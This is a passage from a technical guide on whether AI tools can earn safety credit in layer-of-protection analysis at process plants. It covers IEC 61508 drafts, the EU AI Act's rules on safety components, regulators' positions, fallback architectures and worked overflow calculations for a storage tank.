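The third edition has reached its final vote. IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026. The catalogue entry for the general part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), lists the edition as still in development, with voting to close on 13 November 2026. The entry's summary of changes includes a clarification on AI, but the IEC summary for the software part does not mention AI.

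The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, which fits a final vote in November. The forecast may be out of date, because the same page dates the earlier voting draft to early 2026, a year later than IEC circulated it.

TS 22440 is further behind. It is a technical specification, meant to contain the requirements that TR 5469 lacks. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for its first part from the German standards body DIN, lists three uses: AI within a safety function, conventional functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, and covers machine learning in particular detail. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* shows that comments on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed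 on 11 April 2026. A committee draft still has to be revised and approved.

IEC could therefore publish the new IEC 61508 before TS 22440 is ready. The standard would then cover class II only in combination with unpublished requirements. A certification body could assess a product against a draft, but the certificate might not remain valid if the text changed. The IEC draft carries a warning that it "should not be used for reference purposes".

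A new edition of IEC 61508 does not automatically change IEC 61511, so a process plant should check IEC 61511 as well. Before the vendor starts work, the site should agree with its assessor on which edition of IEC 61508 applies.

### Can anyone certify an AI safety function?

Invanta's NeuraSafe camera, described earlier, shows that an AI system can obtain a SIL certificate. Its SIL 1 certificate covers only the detection of people near dangerous machines, so it gives a tank operator no evidence about overflows. The SIL of a machinery function that people trigger every day is also defined by dangerous failures per hour, so an analyst cannot convert "SIL 1" on such a certificate into a PFD of 0.1.

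The example shows that a certification body was willing to accept one narrow AI function at the lowest level. Testers can repeatedly place a person in a camera's field of view, varying clothing, light and posture, but they cannot stage every kind of control failure at a chemical plant in the same way.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) takes a position between accepting AI and refusing it. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, wrote it with a working group that included a former HSE inspector and a former nuclear inspector. They find that the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so any attempt to show compliance will have a gap that developers have to fill with alternative safety arguments. They still expect developers to justify each use against the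 principles of the existing standards, and acknowledge that engineers have no agreed norms for good practice in AI safety.

Koelemij would go further and keep protection layers deterministic, which in practice excludes most learned models. But a frozen network is deterministic in the sense that it gives the same output for the same input, and it can still be wrong about a fault absent from its training data. Lundteigen's objection about incomplete training data is stronger because it applies even to a frozen model.

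The disagreement is partly about how much risk reduction the certificate has to support. At SIL 1, a developer with a small model, a well-defined hazard and a few hundred independent tests could make a credible case. SIL 2 would take at least 299 independent trials without a miss, as calculated earlier, and more if the sensor and valve use up part of the permitted PFD. For Class III models, nobody has agreed what evidence would be enough at any SIL.

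Before paying for a certified tool, the site should ask for the full certificate and the safety manual, and check these points:

| Point to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Standard and edition | "Complies with TR 5469", or with a draft |
| Certified item | Only the computer or the software library, not the model |
| Function | Detects people, when the site needs to detect overflows |
| Model version | No version given, or an update since the assessment |
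| Conditions of use | Sensors, filling rates or lighting that the site does not have |
| Missed events | A PFD for hardware failures only |

If the tank tool's certificate covers only the computer, the site can use the computer's failure rate in its calculation. To count the tool as a second layer beside the alarm, the site also needs the tool's miss rate from site trials, a separate transmitter and valve, and an assessment of the complete function.

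## Check what regulators and the law require

A SIL certificate covers only the engineering, so the site also has to check the law. A tool that only advises can fall under different rules once a risk analysis relies on it. The European Union has the most explicit rules. British and American process-safety regulators mostly apply general duties that are older than these tools, while nuclear and aviation regulators have published papers specifically about AI.

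### What the EU AI Act means by a safety component

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its main duties for high-risk AI systems, which include certain safety components. The definition of a safety component changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
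- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

The provider, usually the vendor, determines the intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), evidence of that purpose includes instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The draft lists safety functions such as detecting abnormal behaviour that may lead to physical harm, detecting wear in safety-related parts, and supervising another safety component. A vendor that advertises the tank tool as a way to prevent overflows has therefore probably given it a safety function, even if no site claims credit for it.

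An uncredited advisory tool can therefore meet the definition of a safety component. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's example is AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. This AI is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though efficiency is not a safety function. The optimiser that raised the tank's normal level from 90% to 95% could qualify for the same reason.

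It is harder to say when a purely advisory tool's failure endangers anyone. The draft counts missed events, false alarms, drift and late outputs as failures, and it describes endangerment as an increase in hazard. If the tank tool misses an overflow but the alarm and trip still work as they would have without it, the vendor can argue that the hazard has not increased. That argument fails if the crew dismisses the alarm because the AI screen is still green, since the draft's examples of endangerment include preventing a protective response.

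### Two routes from safety component to high-risk

A safety component is high-risk only if it also meets the conditions of one of two routes.

| Route | Further conditions | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated products (Annex I) | The component belongs to a product under listed EU product law, and that law requires third-party assessment because of health and safety risks | 2 August 2028 |
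| Critical infrastructure (Annex III) | The operator uses it to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | 2 December 2027 |

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, the second route also requires a government to have designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. An operator does not have to tell the vendor about its designation, and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

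The petrol tank tool would probably not be high-risk by either route, whether or not the risk analysis credits it. The Seveso III Directive, which governs major-accident sites in the EU, is not among the product laws in Annex I. Software that reads data from a process historian is not obviously part of a regulated product, and an ordinary storage tank operates at too low a pressure to count as pressure equipment. The infrastructure list includes gas but not petrol.

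Small changes to the tool could alter this result. The Commission gives two process-industry examples of safety components. The first, used in equipment for explosive atmospheres, is AI that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown. The second, used in pressure equipment, is AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective action. Each would be high-risk if the product also required third-party assessment. Under the draft, a product still meets that condition if its manufacturer is allowed to avoid an outside assessor by applying harmonised standards, which are European standards that give a legal presumption of compliance.

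### What the Commission says about warnings

Suppose the tool instead monitors a storage vessel at a gas supplier designated as a critical entity. The closest guidance is a set of examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, including shutdown | Yes | None beyond the description |
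| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | No | One precaution among several, not essential for safe operation |
| Predicts a sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
| Recognises heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | A failure could leave a possible collapse undetected |
| Predicts maintenance needs of a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems remain independently operational |
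| Patrols a heating plant with robots that only detect | No | Cannot intervene or avert danger |

These examples do not give a consistent rule for advisory tools. The robot is not high-risk because it cannot intervene, but software that predicts a sewage overflow may not be able to intervene either. The bridge system is high-risk, even though the Commission says operators do not need it to manage bridges and compares it to an emergency button. The difference seems to be whether the tool directly protects people and structures, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about an overflow warning.

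The outage warning and the pipeline tool are excluded for a similar reason: the infrastructure has other protection that works without the AI. A site can support that reason with the earlier calculation by showing that the scenario still meets its limit when the analyst gives the tool a credit of 1. If the site needs the tool's credit to meet the limit, its LOPA worksheet becomes evidence that safe operation relies on the AI. Claiming credit could therefore change the tool's legal status even if the software stays the same.

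Article 6(3) offers another possible exemption. It covers some Annex III systems, including those that only do preparatory work for a decision. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the draft, a system that produces a specific recommendation cannot count as preparatory. Good alarm design calls for clear instructions such as "close the inlet valve", but giving them makes the exemption harder to claim.

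All of this guidance is provisional. The European Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July 2026, and its web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still calls it a draft. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft quotes the old definition because the Commission published it before the Omnibus became law, but its account of a safety function closely matches the new wording.

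### When the site becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a vendor sells the gas supplier a tool for scheduling deliveries, and the supplier's engineers then enter it in a LOPA as a protection layer, the supplier may become the provider of a high-risk system. No court has decided whether a LOPA entry is enough to change a tool's intended purpose, but written instructions for operators to rely on the tool would strengthen the case that the purpose has changed.

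The original vendor normally has to help the new provider. Under the Omnibus, this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the vendor does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and many vendors have a commercial reason to include such a clause. The new provider could then have to demonstrate compliance for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

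### The duties and the postponed dates

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places the duties for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 27 of the Act. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of training and test data, write technical documentation, build in event logs and human oversight, and run a quality management system. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The operator must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

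Much of this evidence would also support a claim for credit, but none of it amounts to a PFD. A declared accuracy figure can have the same faults as the vendor's 95%. High-risk status also does not guarantee an outside check. According to a recital in the Omnibus, designated assessment bodies are currently relevant to only one category in Annex III, biometric systems, so a provider of AI for critical infrastructure assesses its own product.

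The duties for critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028, partly because the harmonised standards were late. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the first of these standards, on quality management, had just come out and that the others for high-risk AI were still in development. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension.

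A system already on the market before its date falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This rule applies to each type and model, so a vendor could keep selling new copies of an unchanged tool. The Omnibus does not settle whether a retrained model is a significant change, which matters a lot for software with frequent updates. A site that plans to rely on the transition should ask the vendor for its position in writing and record the system's legal status on the same change form it uses for thresholds and model versions.

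### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Part A of its Annex I covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For Part A products, the manufacturer must use a notified body for the assessment, which is an independent organisation that an EU country has approved for the work. For other products, a manufacturer can sometimes apply harmonised standards and do the assessment alone.

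The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A camera that keeps learning on the factory floor clearly fits the term. It is less clear whether a camera with a frozen model does, because its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer changes. A manufacturer could argue that the rule does not apply to a frozen model, but a cautious one would involve a notified body anyway. Invanta's SIL 1 certificate for its people-detecting camera does not settle whether the rule applies, because SIL certification is separate from assessment under the regulation.

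Under the Omnibus, AI in machinery can still be high-risk, but the detailed duties will come from the Machinery Regulation instead of directly from the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Third-party assessment will therefore begin about 18 months before that deadline. Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation, but that the regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full. Neither law gives a method for deciding how much credit a compliant system should receive in a risk analysis.

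### What process-safety regulators say

In Britain, HSE has no separate approval scheme for AI safeguards. In its statement on regulating AI, HSE applies the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 to any use of AI that affects health and safety. It expects a risk assessment and controls that reduce the risk, including from cyber attack, as far as is reasonably practicable. Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, operators of sites with large amounts of dangerous substances must also take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents.

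The HSE statement gives no PFD for AI and no criteria for treating an AI tool as a protection layer. A British site therefore has to rely on ordinary good practice, including IEC 61511 and the limits on credit in the fuel-storage guidance. An inspector can ask for the same evidence of independence, testing and maintenance as for any other layer. Claiming credit for an AI tool is not banned, but the site still has to justify any number it claims.

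In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates process safety mainly through a 1992 standard, 29 CFR 1910.119. It contains no rule on AI, but several of its general requirements fit an AI detector:

- The hazard analysis must cover engineering and administrative controls, including detection methods that give early warning of a release.
- The employer must maintain, inspect and test process controls, a group that includes monitoring devices, sensors, alarms and interlocks.
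- The employer must document that equipment follows recognised and generally accepted good engineering practice.
- Changes to technology, equipment or procedures need a management-of-change review.

OSHA does not require LOPA, and its standard allows a qualitative evaluation of what happens when controls fail. The standard therefore neither grants nor forbids a credit of 10 for AI. If a company uses LOPA, an inspector can compare the worksheet with the test records. The standard generally does not cover flammable liquids stored in atmospheric tanks and kept below their boiling point without refrigeration, so it may not apply to the example site. For tanks that are exempt, company policy and other laws may be the only checks on an AI credit.

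### Nuclear power

The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the American NRC and their Canadian counterpart set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The regulators want developers to consider both how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much autonomy it has. They also discuss established safety engineering, human factors, the design of the AI and its management over its whole life. The paper is advice, and it gives no failure probability for any kind of AI.

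ONR does not prohibit AI in safety roles outright, but the plant's licence holder must justify using it. For computer-based safety systems, ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles* call for two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" means that engineers built the system to high standards at every stage. "Independent confidence-building" means that people outside the development team examined and tested the finished system. Production excellence is hard to show for a learned model, for the same reasons that a systematic capability grade is hard to justify. Independent statistical tests could contribute to confidence-building, but ONR expects both kinds of evidence.

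British nuclear safety cases routinely include a PFD for computer-based protection, so they could in principle include a PFD for an AI function too. The licence holder would have to support that figure with both kinds of evidence, which is much harder than passing 29 simulated trials.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) describes four levels of AI use, ranging from software that offers insights for a person's decision to machines that decide without human intervention. According to the plan, more autonomy may require closer regulatory scrutiny, but the levels are a planning aid and are not an approval of any particular use. An AI function inside a reactor's protection system would still have to meet existing requirements for independence, quality and tolerance of single failures.

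American reactor licensing uses probabilistic risk assessment heavily, but the strategic plan offers no standard failure rate for AI. Since 2023, NRC policy has allowed applicants to use risk-informed arguments about common-cause failures in digital protection systems. An applicant could try to include a measured miss rate in such an argument. The NRC would judge the evidence for that rate, including whether one software fault could disable several redundant channels at once.

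### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the most detailed scale of human oversight in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The tank equivalents below are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Equivalent at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather or interpret information | Displays an unusual rise in level |
| 1B | Helps a person choose an action | Recommends closing the inlet valve |
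| 2A | Acts as the person directs | Closes the valve after the operator agrees |
| 2B | Decides and acts while a person supervises and can take over | Closes the valve as the operator watches |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person when it needs help | Runs unattended and calls the operator if it detects a fault in itself |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Closes the valve with nobody watching |

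The paper gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2. An AI version of an automatic trip, which has to work even if the operator is absent, would be closer to level 3. The guidance also assumes that the model does not learn in service. In November 2025, EASA built on this guidance by proposing formal specifications for trustworthy AI in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) separately requires aviation rules on AI safety components to take account of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

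An applicant must define the conditions in which the AI will operate and show that the training and test data cover them. It must also verify the finished model on separate data, give the crew explanations they can use, and assess how people and the AI work together. These requirements apply to AI that only advises as well as AI that acts automatically, although their extent depends on the AI's level and on how serious a failure would be. In the process industries, by contrast, a vendor can describe a tool as advisory and provide almost none of this evidence.

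Aviation uses numerical limits for dangerous failures but does not award credits in powers of ten as LOPA does. For a learned model, EASA wants measured performance and an analysis of the model's errors, as well as the rigorous development that conventional aircraft software needs. A designer can derive a requirement for the model from a numerical limit, as Pai did for the no-entry-sign system, but the applicant still has to show that the trained model meets that requirement on real signs.

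## Choose what to do with a tool that does not earn full credit

A lawful AI tool with a genuine certificate may still earn no credit at a particular site. The tank then stays at 0.001 overflows a year, ten times its limit. The site's managers can look for better evidence, spend the money on other protection, or run the tool without counting it as a safeguard.

### Compare the options at the tank

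Every option starts with 0.1 loop failures a year, plus an alarm response and a trip, each with a PFD of 0.1.

| Option | Overflows a year | Evidence needed | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alert to the same crew | 0.001 | None for credit, but a check for harm | Drills with the tool on and off, review of false alerts |
| AI maintenance advice that halves loop failures | 0.0005 | Years of failure records from many similar loops | Prompt repairs, complete failure log |
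| Separate AI detector with its own sensor, logic and valve, and a PFD of 0.1 | 0.0001 | Independent trials and an assessment of the whole function | Proof tests, and re-validation after every relevant change |
| Conventional trip improved to a PFD of 0.01 | 0.0001 | Failure rates, a PFD calculation and compliance with IEC 61511 | More frequent valve tests, strict control of bypasses |

The alert is the cheapest to install, and the extra minutes may help the crew, but the crew already has its credit.

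Maintenance advice might halve the loop failures, but the minimum failure rate that IEC 61511 sets for an ordinary control loop would keep the calculated frequency from falling below about 0.0009. A reduction is also hard to prove. Suppose 100 similar loops fail 10 times in the year before the tool is installed and 5 times in the year after. If the tool had no effect, a drop at least that large would still happen by chance about 15% of the time. With three years of records on each side, and 30 failures followed by 15, that chance falls to about 2%, but the true reduction could still be less than 10%.

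The other two options both just meet the limit. To improve the trip, the site can start with the valve from the earlier worked example, which has 2.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours. If the transmitter has a PFD of 0.002 and the logic unit 0.001, the total PFD with yearly valve tests is about 0.012, which is slightly too high. Testing the valve every six months reduces the total to 0.0076.

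That leaves only 0.0024 for human error. If the tank is in constant use, technicians can leave the trip bypassed or isolated for about 21 hours a year before its PFD exceeds 0.01. This limit would be easier to meet with an interlock that stops filling during a bypass than with a written procedure.

The separate AI detector also needs a new transmitter and valve. Once the site has bought them, a fixed level limit could replace the model and would respond to every overflow that the transmitter measures correctly. It would not miss overflows because of its training data, and the site would not have to re-validate it after a software update. The AI version might share fewer causes of failure with the existing trip, but the site would have to prove that. For an ordinary overflow, improving the trip is the better choice. An AI detector is easier to justify for dangers that no single measurement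 can identify, such as a gas leak that only a camera can see.

A detector that does not earn full credit can still contribute in a fault tree. Suppose its complete layer has a PFD of 0.25. LOPA would give the layer no credit, but if it is independent, it stops three overflows in four. Counting it would let the trip have a PFD of 0.04 instead of 0.01, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.04 is 0.0001. The site would have to maintain two weaker layers instead of one stronger one, so this makes sense mainly when the trip is hard to improve.

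### Use AI without relying on it

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 favors an architecture that stays safe when a part fails, rather than one that depends only on improving the AI. It describes three arrangements that engineers can use separately or together.

In the first, a simple conventional function limits what the AI can do. Suppose an AI optimiser chooses how fast to fill the tank and how high. A fixed limit on the level might be too loose for fast filling, because liquid keeps entering while the valve closes. The limit should therefore depend on the filling rate:

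highest permitted level = 100% − filling rate × (detection time + closing time)

If detection and closing together take three minutes, the limit is 97% when the tank fills by one percentage point a minute and 94% when it fills by two. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too tight, the AI may end up merely copying the limiter, which removes the reason for having the AI.

For more complicated processes, TR 5469 suggests barrier functions, which are mathematical limits that define a region the process will not leave, even under the worst control action within a stated range. These regions tend to be conservative and do not return the process to safer conditions, so engineers can use the boundary to signal a switch to a conventional controller.

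The second arrangement is switching, in which a supervisor watches the AI's inputs, outputs or internal state and hands over to a conventional controller or a safe action such as turning off the power. The supervisor has to switch while the fallback can still prevent the accident. If an AI controller makes one dangerous error a year, the supervisor and fallback together must stop nine out of ten of those errors to match the 0.1 failures a year assumed for the conventional loop. Under TR 5469, developers should establish which AI faults the monitor detects, how those faults show up during operation, how well different monitors perform, and what action follows detection. A monitor can itself use AI, but the developer then has to justify how independent it is of the system it watches.

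The third arrangement uses redundant channels that work differently, such as an AI detector beside a conventional trip. Its reliability depends heavily on how engineers combine the channels. Suppose the conventional trip has a PFD of 0.01, the AI channel has a PFD of 0.1, and they fail independently. If either channel can close the valve, protection fails only when both channels fail, which has a probability of 0.001. If both must agree before the valve closes, the probability of failure rises to about 0.11. Engineers might require agreement to avoid false shutdowns, but then a missed detection by the AI channel prevents the better channel from closing the valve. Letting either channel close the valve allows more false shutdowns, since an AI channel with one false alert a week would stop deliveries 52 times a year.

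TR 5469 also suggests making several AI channels differ in their teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. By contrast, the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, says that redundancy is difficult to obtain from several machine-learning components at present. It assesses a group of models that combine their answers as one component. Treating the group this way is the safer starting point because two models can often miss the same events, but a developer who tests a particular pair together could show that it provides more redundancy than this assumes.

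| Arrangement | Where the credit sits | Credit for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional limits on the AI | The limiter, if it is independent and can stop the flow | 1 |
| Supervisor with a fallback | The supervisor and fallback as one layer | 1 |
| AI beside a conventional trip, either can act | The conventional trip, plus any proven extra from the AI | 1 until trials show more |
| AI and conventional trip must agree | The combination, which is weaker than the trip alone | None, and the trip loses credit |

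A limiter in the process control system is subject to the same limits on credit as any other layer there.

The Liaison Council distinguishes a mechanism that corrects the AI's output from a safety system, such as an interlock, that protects the equipment whatever the AI does. A correcting mechanism can reduce the rigour required of the model by one level if it operates constantly and its designers follow the safety standards. With an independent safety system, the model may need no safety requirement. Under the guidelines, machine-learning components cannot carry SIL 2 or higher, and a component that meets the guidelines' own top level does not automatically qualify for use at SIL 1.

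### A working installation in Japan

*"A world's first" is now routine*, from the industrial control system supplier Yokogawa, describes an AI controller at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The AI operates two valves on a distillation column to keep the liquid level steady and reduce steam use. Conventional automation had failed to do this, so operators had set the valves by hand.

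Yokogawa trained the model on a plant simulator. Operators then entered its suggested valve settings themselves before the AI controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022. A revised version ran for about another year before Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption. The company reports that steam use fell by 40%.

The AI needs no safety credit in this design. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they were not worried because the plant has safety instrumentation and they can stop the AI and return to normal control. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023), a Yokogawa vice president also attributes safety to the existing interlocks and says the company checked the model against the Japanese guidelines. Managers from both companies had served on the committee that wrote those guidelines, so the check was not an outside review. Neither account includes a failure probability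 for the AI.

The fallback may also be weaker than it sounds. Before the AI, the column needed manual intervention around the clock. Afterwards, according to the vice president, the operator "did not need to do anything". Returning to normal control therefore gives a difficult manual task back to people who no longer practise it. If the crew struggled, the interlocks would still protect the plant, but they might have to act more often.

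Yokogawa (2025) reports a similar installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents control acid gas removal. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* explains that Yokogawa connected the agents to its existing control system so they could use the plant's safety functions. Most of the published evidence on these projects comes from Yokogawa, the supplier, which also supported Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. This evidence shows that companies will run AI on a hazardous process without giving it safety credit, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often the AI fails.

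### The case for more generous credit

Supporters of AI tools can fairly complain of a double standard, because many crews get a credit of 10 without any drill records, while an AI tool may get no credit even if its vendor has hundreds of test results.

One reply is that engineers understand human failure better. Decades of research link errors to stress, fatigue, practice and the time available, and an analyst can check those conditions on site. Nobody has comparable general figures for the many kinds of AI model. This is only partly convincing, because a general figure is weak evidence for a crew that has never practised the response. But an important difference remains, because one weakness in an AI model can cause misses at every site that uses it, while human errors vary with the crew.

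Testability favours AI more than its critics admit. A vendor can replay 299 simulated overflows in a day, while 20 operators who each do one drill a year would need about 15 years to complete as many drills. The hard part is making the simulated overflows independent and realistic. If the vendor can do that, an assessor has no good reason to reject the result just because it came from software.

Independence is the strongest reply to the objection that software is held to a stricter standard than people. The independence rule counts a crew only once, so it would also deny extra credit to a second operator on the same shift.

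Holding the crew and the AI tool to the same standard may not help the site. If the crew has no drill records, the analyst may have to remove its credit too, and the calculated frequency would rise from 0.001 to 0.01 a year. The double standard is a good reason to test operators properly, but it doesn't justify crediting an untested AI tool. If a separate AI layer has passed suitable trials and the site maintains it, it should get the same credit of 10 as a well-drilled crew.

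AI may also detect events that nothing else does. The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes a Yokogawa tool that estimates pipe wall thickness from operating data. Corrosion sometimes speeds up between periodic inspections, and the tool is meant to detect this early enough for maintenance engineers to measure the pipe. If the resulting repairs prevented half of the leaks, LOPA's rounding would still give the tool no credit. A fault tree or a lower initiating event frequency could represent the benefit, provided that the site had evidence of prevented leaks. A tool that is the only detector cannot share a cause of failure with another detector, but no other instrument can reveal the events it misses.

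The third argument is that refusing credit keeps useful tools out of plants. Comments from plant owners in the Liaison Council guidelines support it. One owner would leave only non-critical equipment to AI because nobody had sufficiently assessed the AI's reliability, and added that such equipment might not need inspection anyway. AI tools would then never build a track record on critical equipment.

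ENEOS and Aramco show that this does not always happen, because lower energy use or a lighter workload can pay for a tool. The cost of a warning system whose only benefit is safety is harder to justify and may depend on credit. A site can still run the system without credit and record every warning, miss and response. After some years it may have enough evidence to claim credit, although rare events will still require simulated trials. If the site took credit before collecting that evidence, the plant's risk would be higher than its calculation shows.

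### Enter the harms of an uncredited tool

An analyst who gives a tool a credit of 1 claims no benefit from it, but the tool may still affect risk. For an advisory tool at usage level C, the analyst therefore has to confirm that the plant meets its limit without the tool and check whether the tool adds risk.

Staff may gradually come to rely on the tool. During the first 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators telephoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. Staff now tell Yokogawa that the current model's reliability is "100%". Their experience may justify confidence in normal operation, but no finite record can prove 100% reliability. People who believe that number have little reason to practise without the AI.

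Other safeguards can also weaken as a plant comes to depend more on the tool. In one case from the Liaison Council, an AI system grades corrosion in photographs of pipes, while engineers continue their usual patrols as a second check. The listed benefits also include fewer visual inspections over large areas, but a site that cuts inspections loses some of that second check. If engineers stop checking the pipes that the AI grades as sound, the case summary moves the same software into a stricter category of human oversight, because a wrong answer could then go uncorrected.

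In the tank example, the analyst can enter each harm in the term it changes. The values below are illustrative, and each row makes only one change to the original 0.001 case.

| Harm | Change in the calculation | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|
| Crew responds less well when the tool is silent | PFD of the alarm response rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Site tests the trip every two years instead of every year | PFD of the trip rises from 0.1 to 0.19 | 0.0019 |
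| Advice delays repairs to the control valve | Loop failures rise from 0.1 to 0.15 a year | 0.0015 |
| Operators follow wrong advice about transfers | New initiating event at 0.01 a year | 0.002 |

If all four happened together, the tank would overflow about 0.0076 times a year, nearly eight times as often as before. The original worksheet would still show 0.001 unless someone updated it.

Wrong advice needs its own line because it starts a new accident sequence. The analyst can estimate its frequency as:

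initiating events a year = N × w × a × h

Here N is the number of recommendations a year, w is the share that are wrong, a is the chance that an operator follows a wrong one, and h is the chance that following it would make the tank overflow if no protection worked. With 50 transfer recommendations a year, w = 0.01, a = 0.2 and h = 0.1, the result is 0.01 a year.

The usual credit for the crew does not apply to this sequence, because operators who have just accepted the advice may explain away the high-level alarm. That leaves only the trip, which at a PFD of 0.1 allows another 0.001 overflows a year and doubles the original total. Even if the site improves the trip to a PFD of 0.01, wrong advice adds 0.0001 overflows a year and brings the total to 0.0002, twice the limit.

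The site can count N from the software's log. To estimate w, engineers can review a random sample of recommendations, though finding no errors in 299 would show only that w is probably below 1%. They can use drills that include wrong advice to estimate a. If these numbers are too uncertain, it is simpler to stop the tool from recommending transfers and keep the overflow warning.

### Keep a short credit record

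The next analyst to review the tank needs to know why the tool received credit and what would end that credit. The Liaison Council provides a template for recording AI reliability assessments, which a company can use to explain its decisions internally and to outsiders. A record for LOPA can be much shorter, but it should name one person responsible for it, in line with Koelemij's call for clear ownership of AI-supported decisions.

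The table shows two possible records for the tank. The first assumes the site has improved the trip and uses the AI only as an extra warning. The second assumes the site has kept the old trip and installed a separate AI detector.

| Entry | Extra warning | Separate detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Level control fails and the tank overflows | Same |
| Tool and version | Product, model version, threshold and inputs | Same, plus transmitter, logic unit and valve |
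| Credit | 1 | 10 |
| Grounds | Same crew already has credit for the alarm | Own equipment; 59 independent trials without a miss; hardware PFD and downtime within the rest of the 0.1; assessed to IEC 61511 |
| Frequency without the tool | 0.0001 a year | 0.001 a year |
| Possible harms | Crew tested with the tool off; transfer advice disabled | False shutdowns counted; trip tests still yearly |
| Owner and next review | Named person and date | Named person and date |
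| Withdraw if | Drills get worse, trip tests are late or staff use the warning in place of another check | A relevant change lacks re-validation, a proof test is late, a bypass exceeds its limit or the tool misses a real event |
| Action on withdrawal | Turn off the warning and retrain the crew | Set the credit to 1 and stop deliveries or add temporary protection |

The record for the separate detector should list a single missed event as grounds for withdrawing credit, even though a PFD of 0.1 allows one miss in ten demands. The tank has a demand only about once in ten years, so the site should expect a miss about once a century. A miss in the first few years suggests that the trials did not represent real overflows. The PFD should then stay at 1, which gives no credit, until engineers have found and corrected the cause and tested the detector on new cases.
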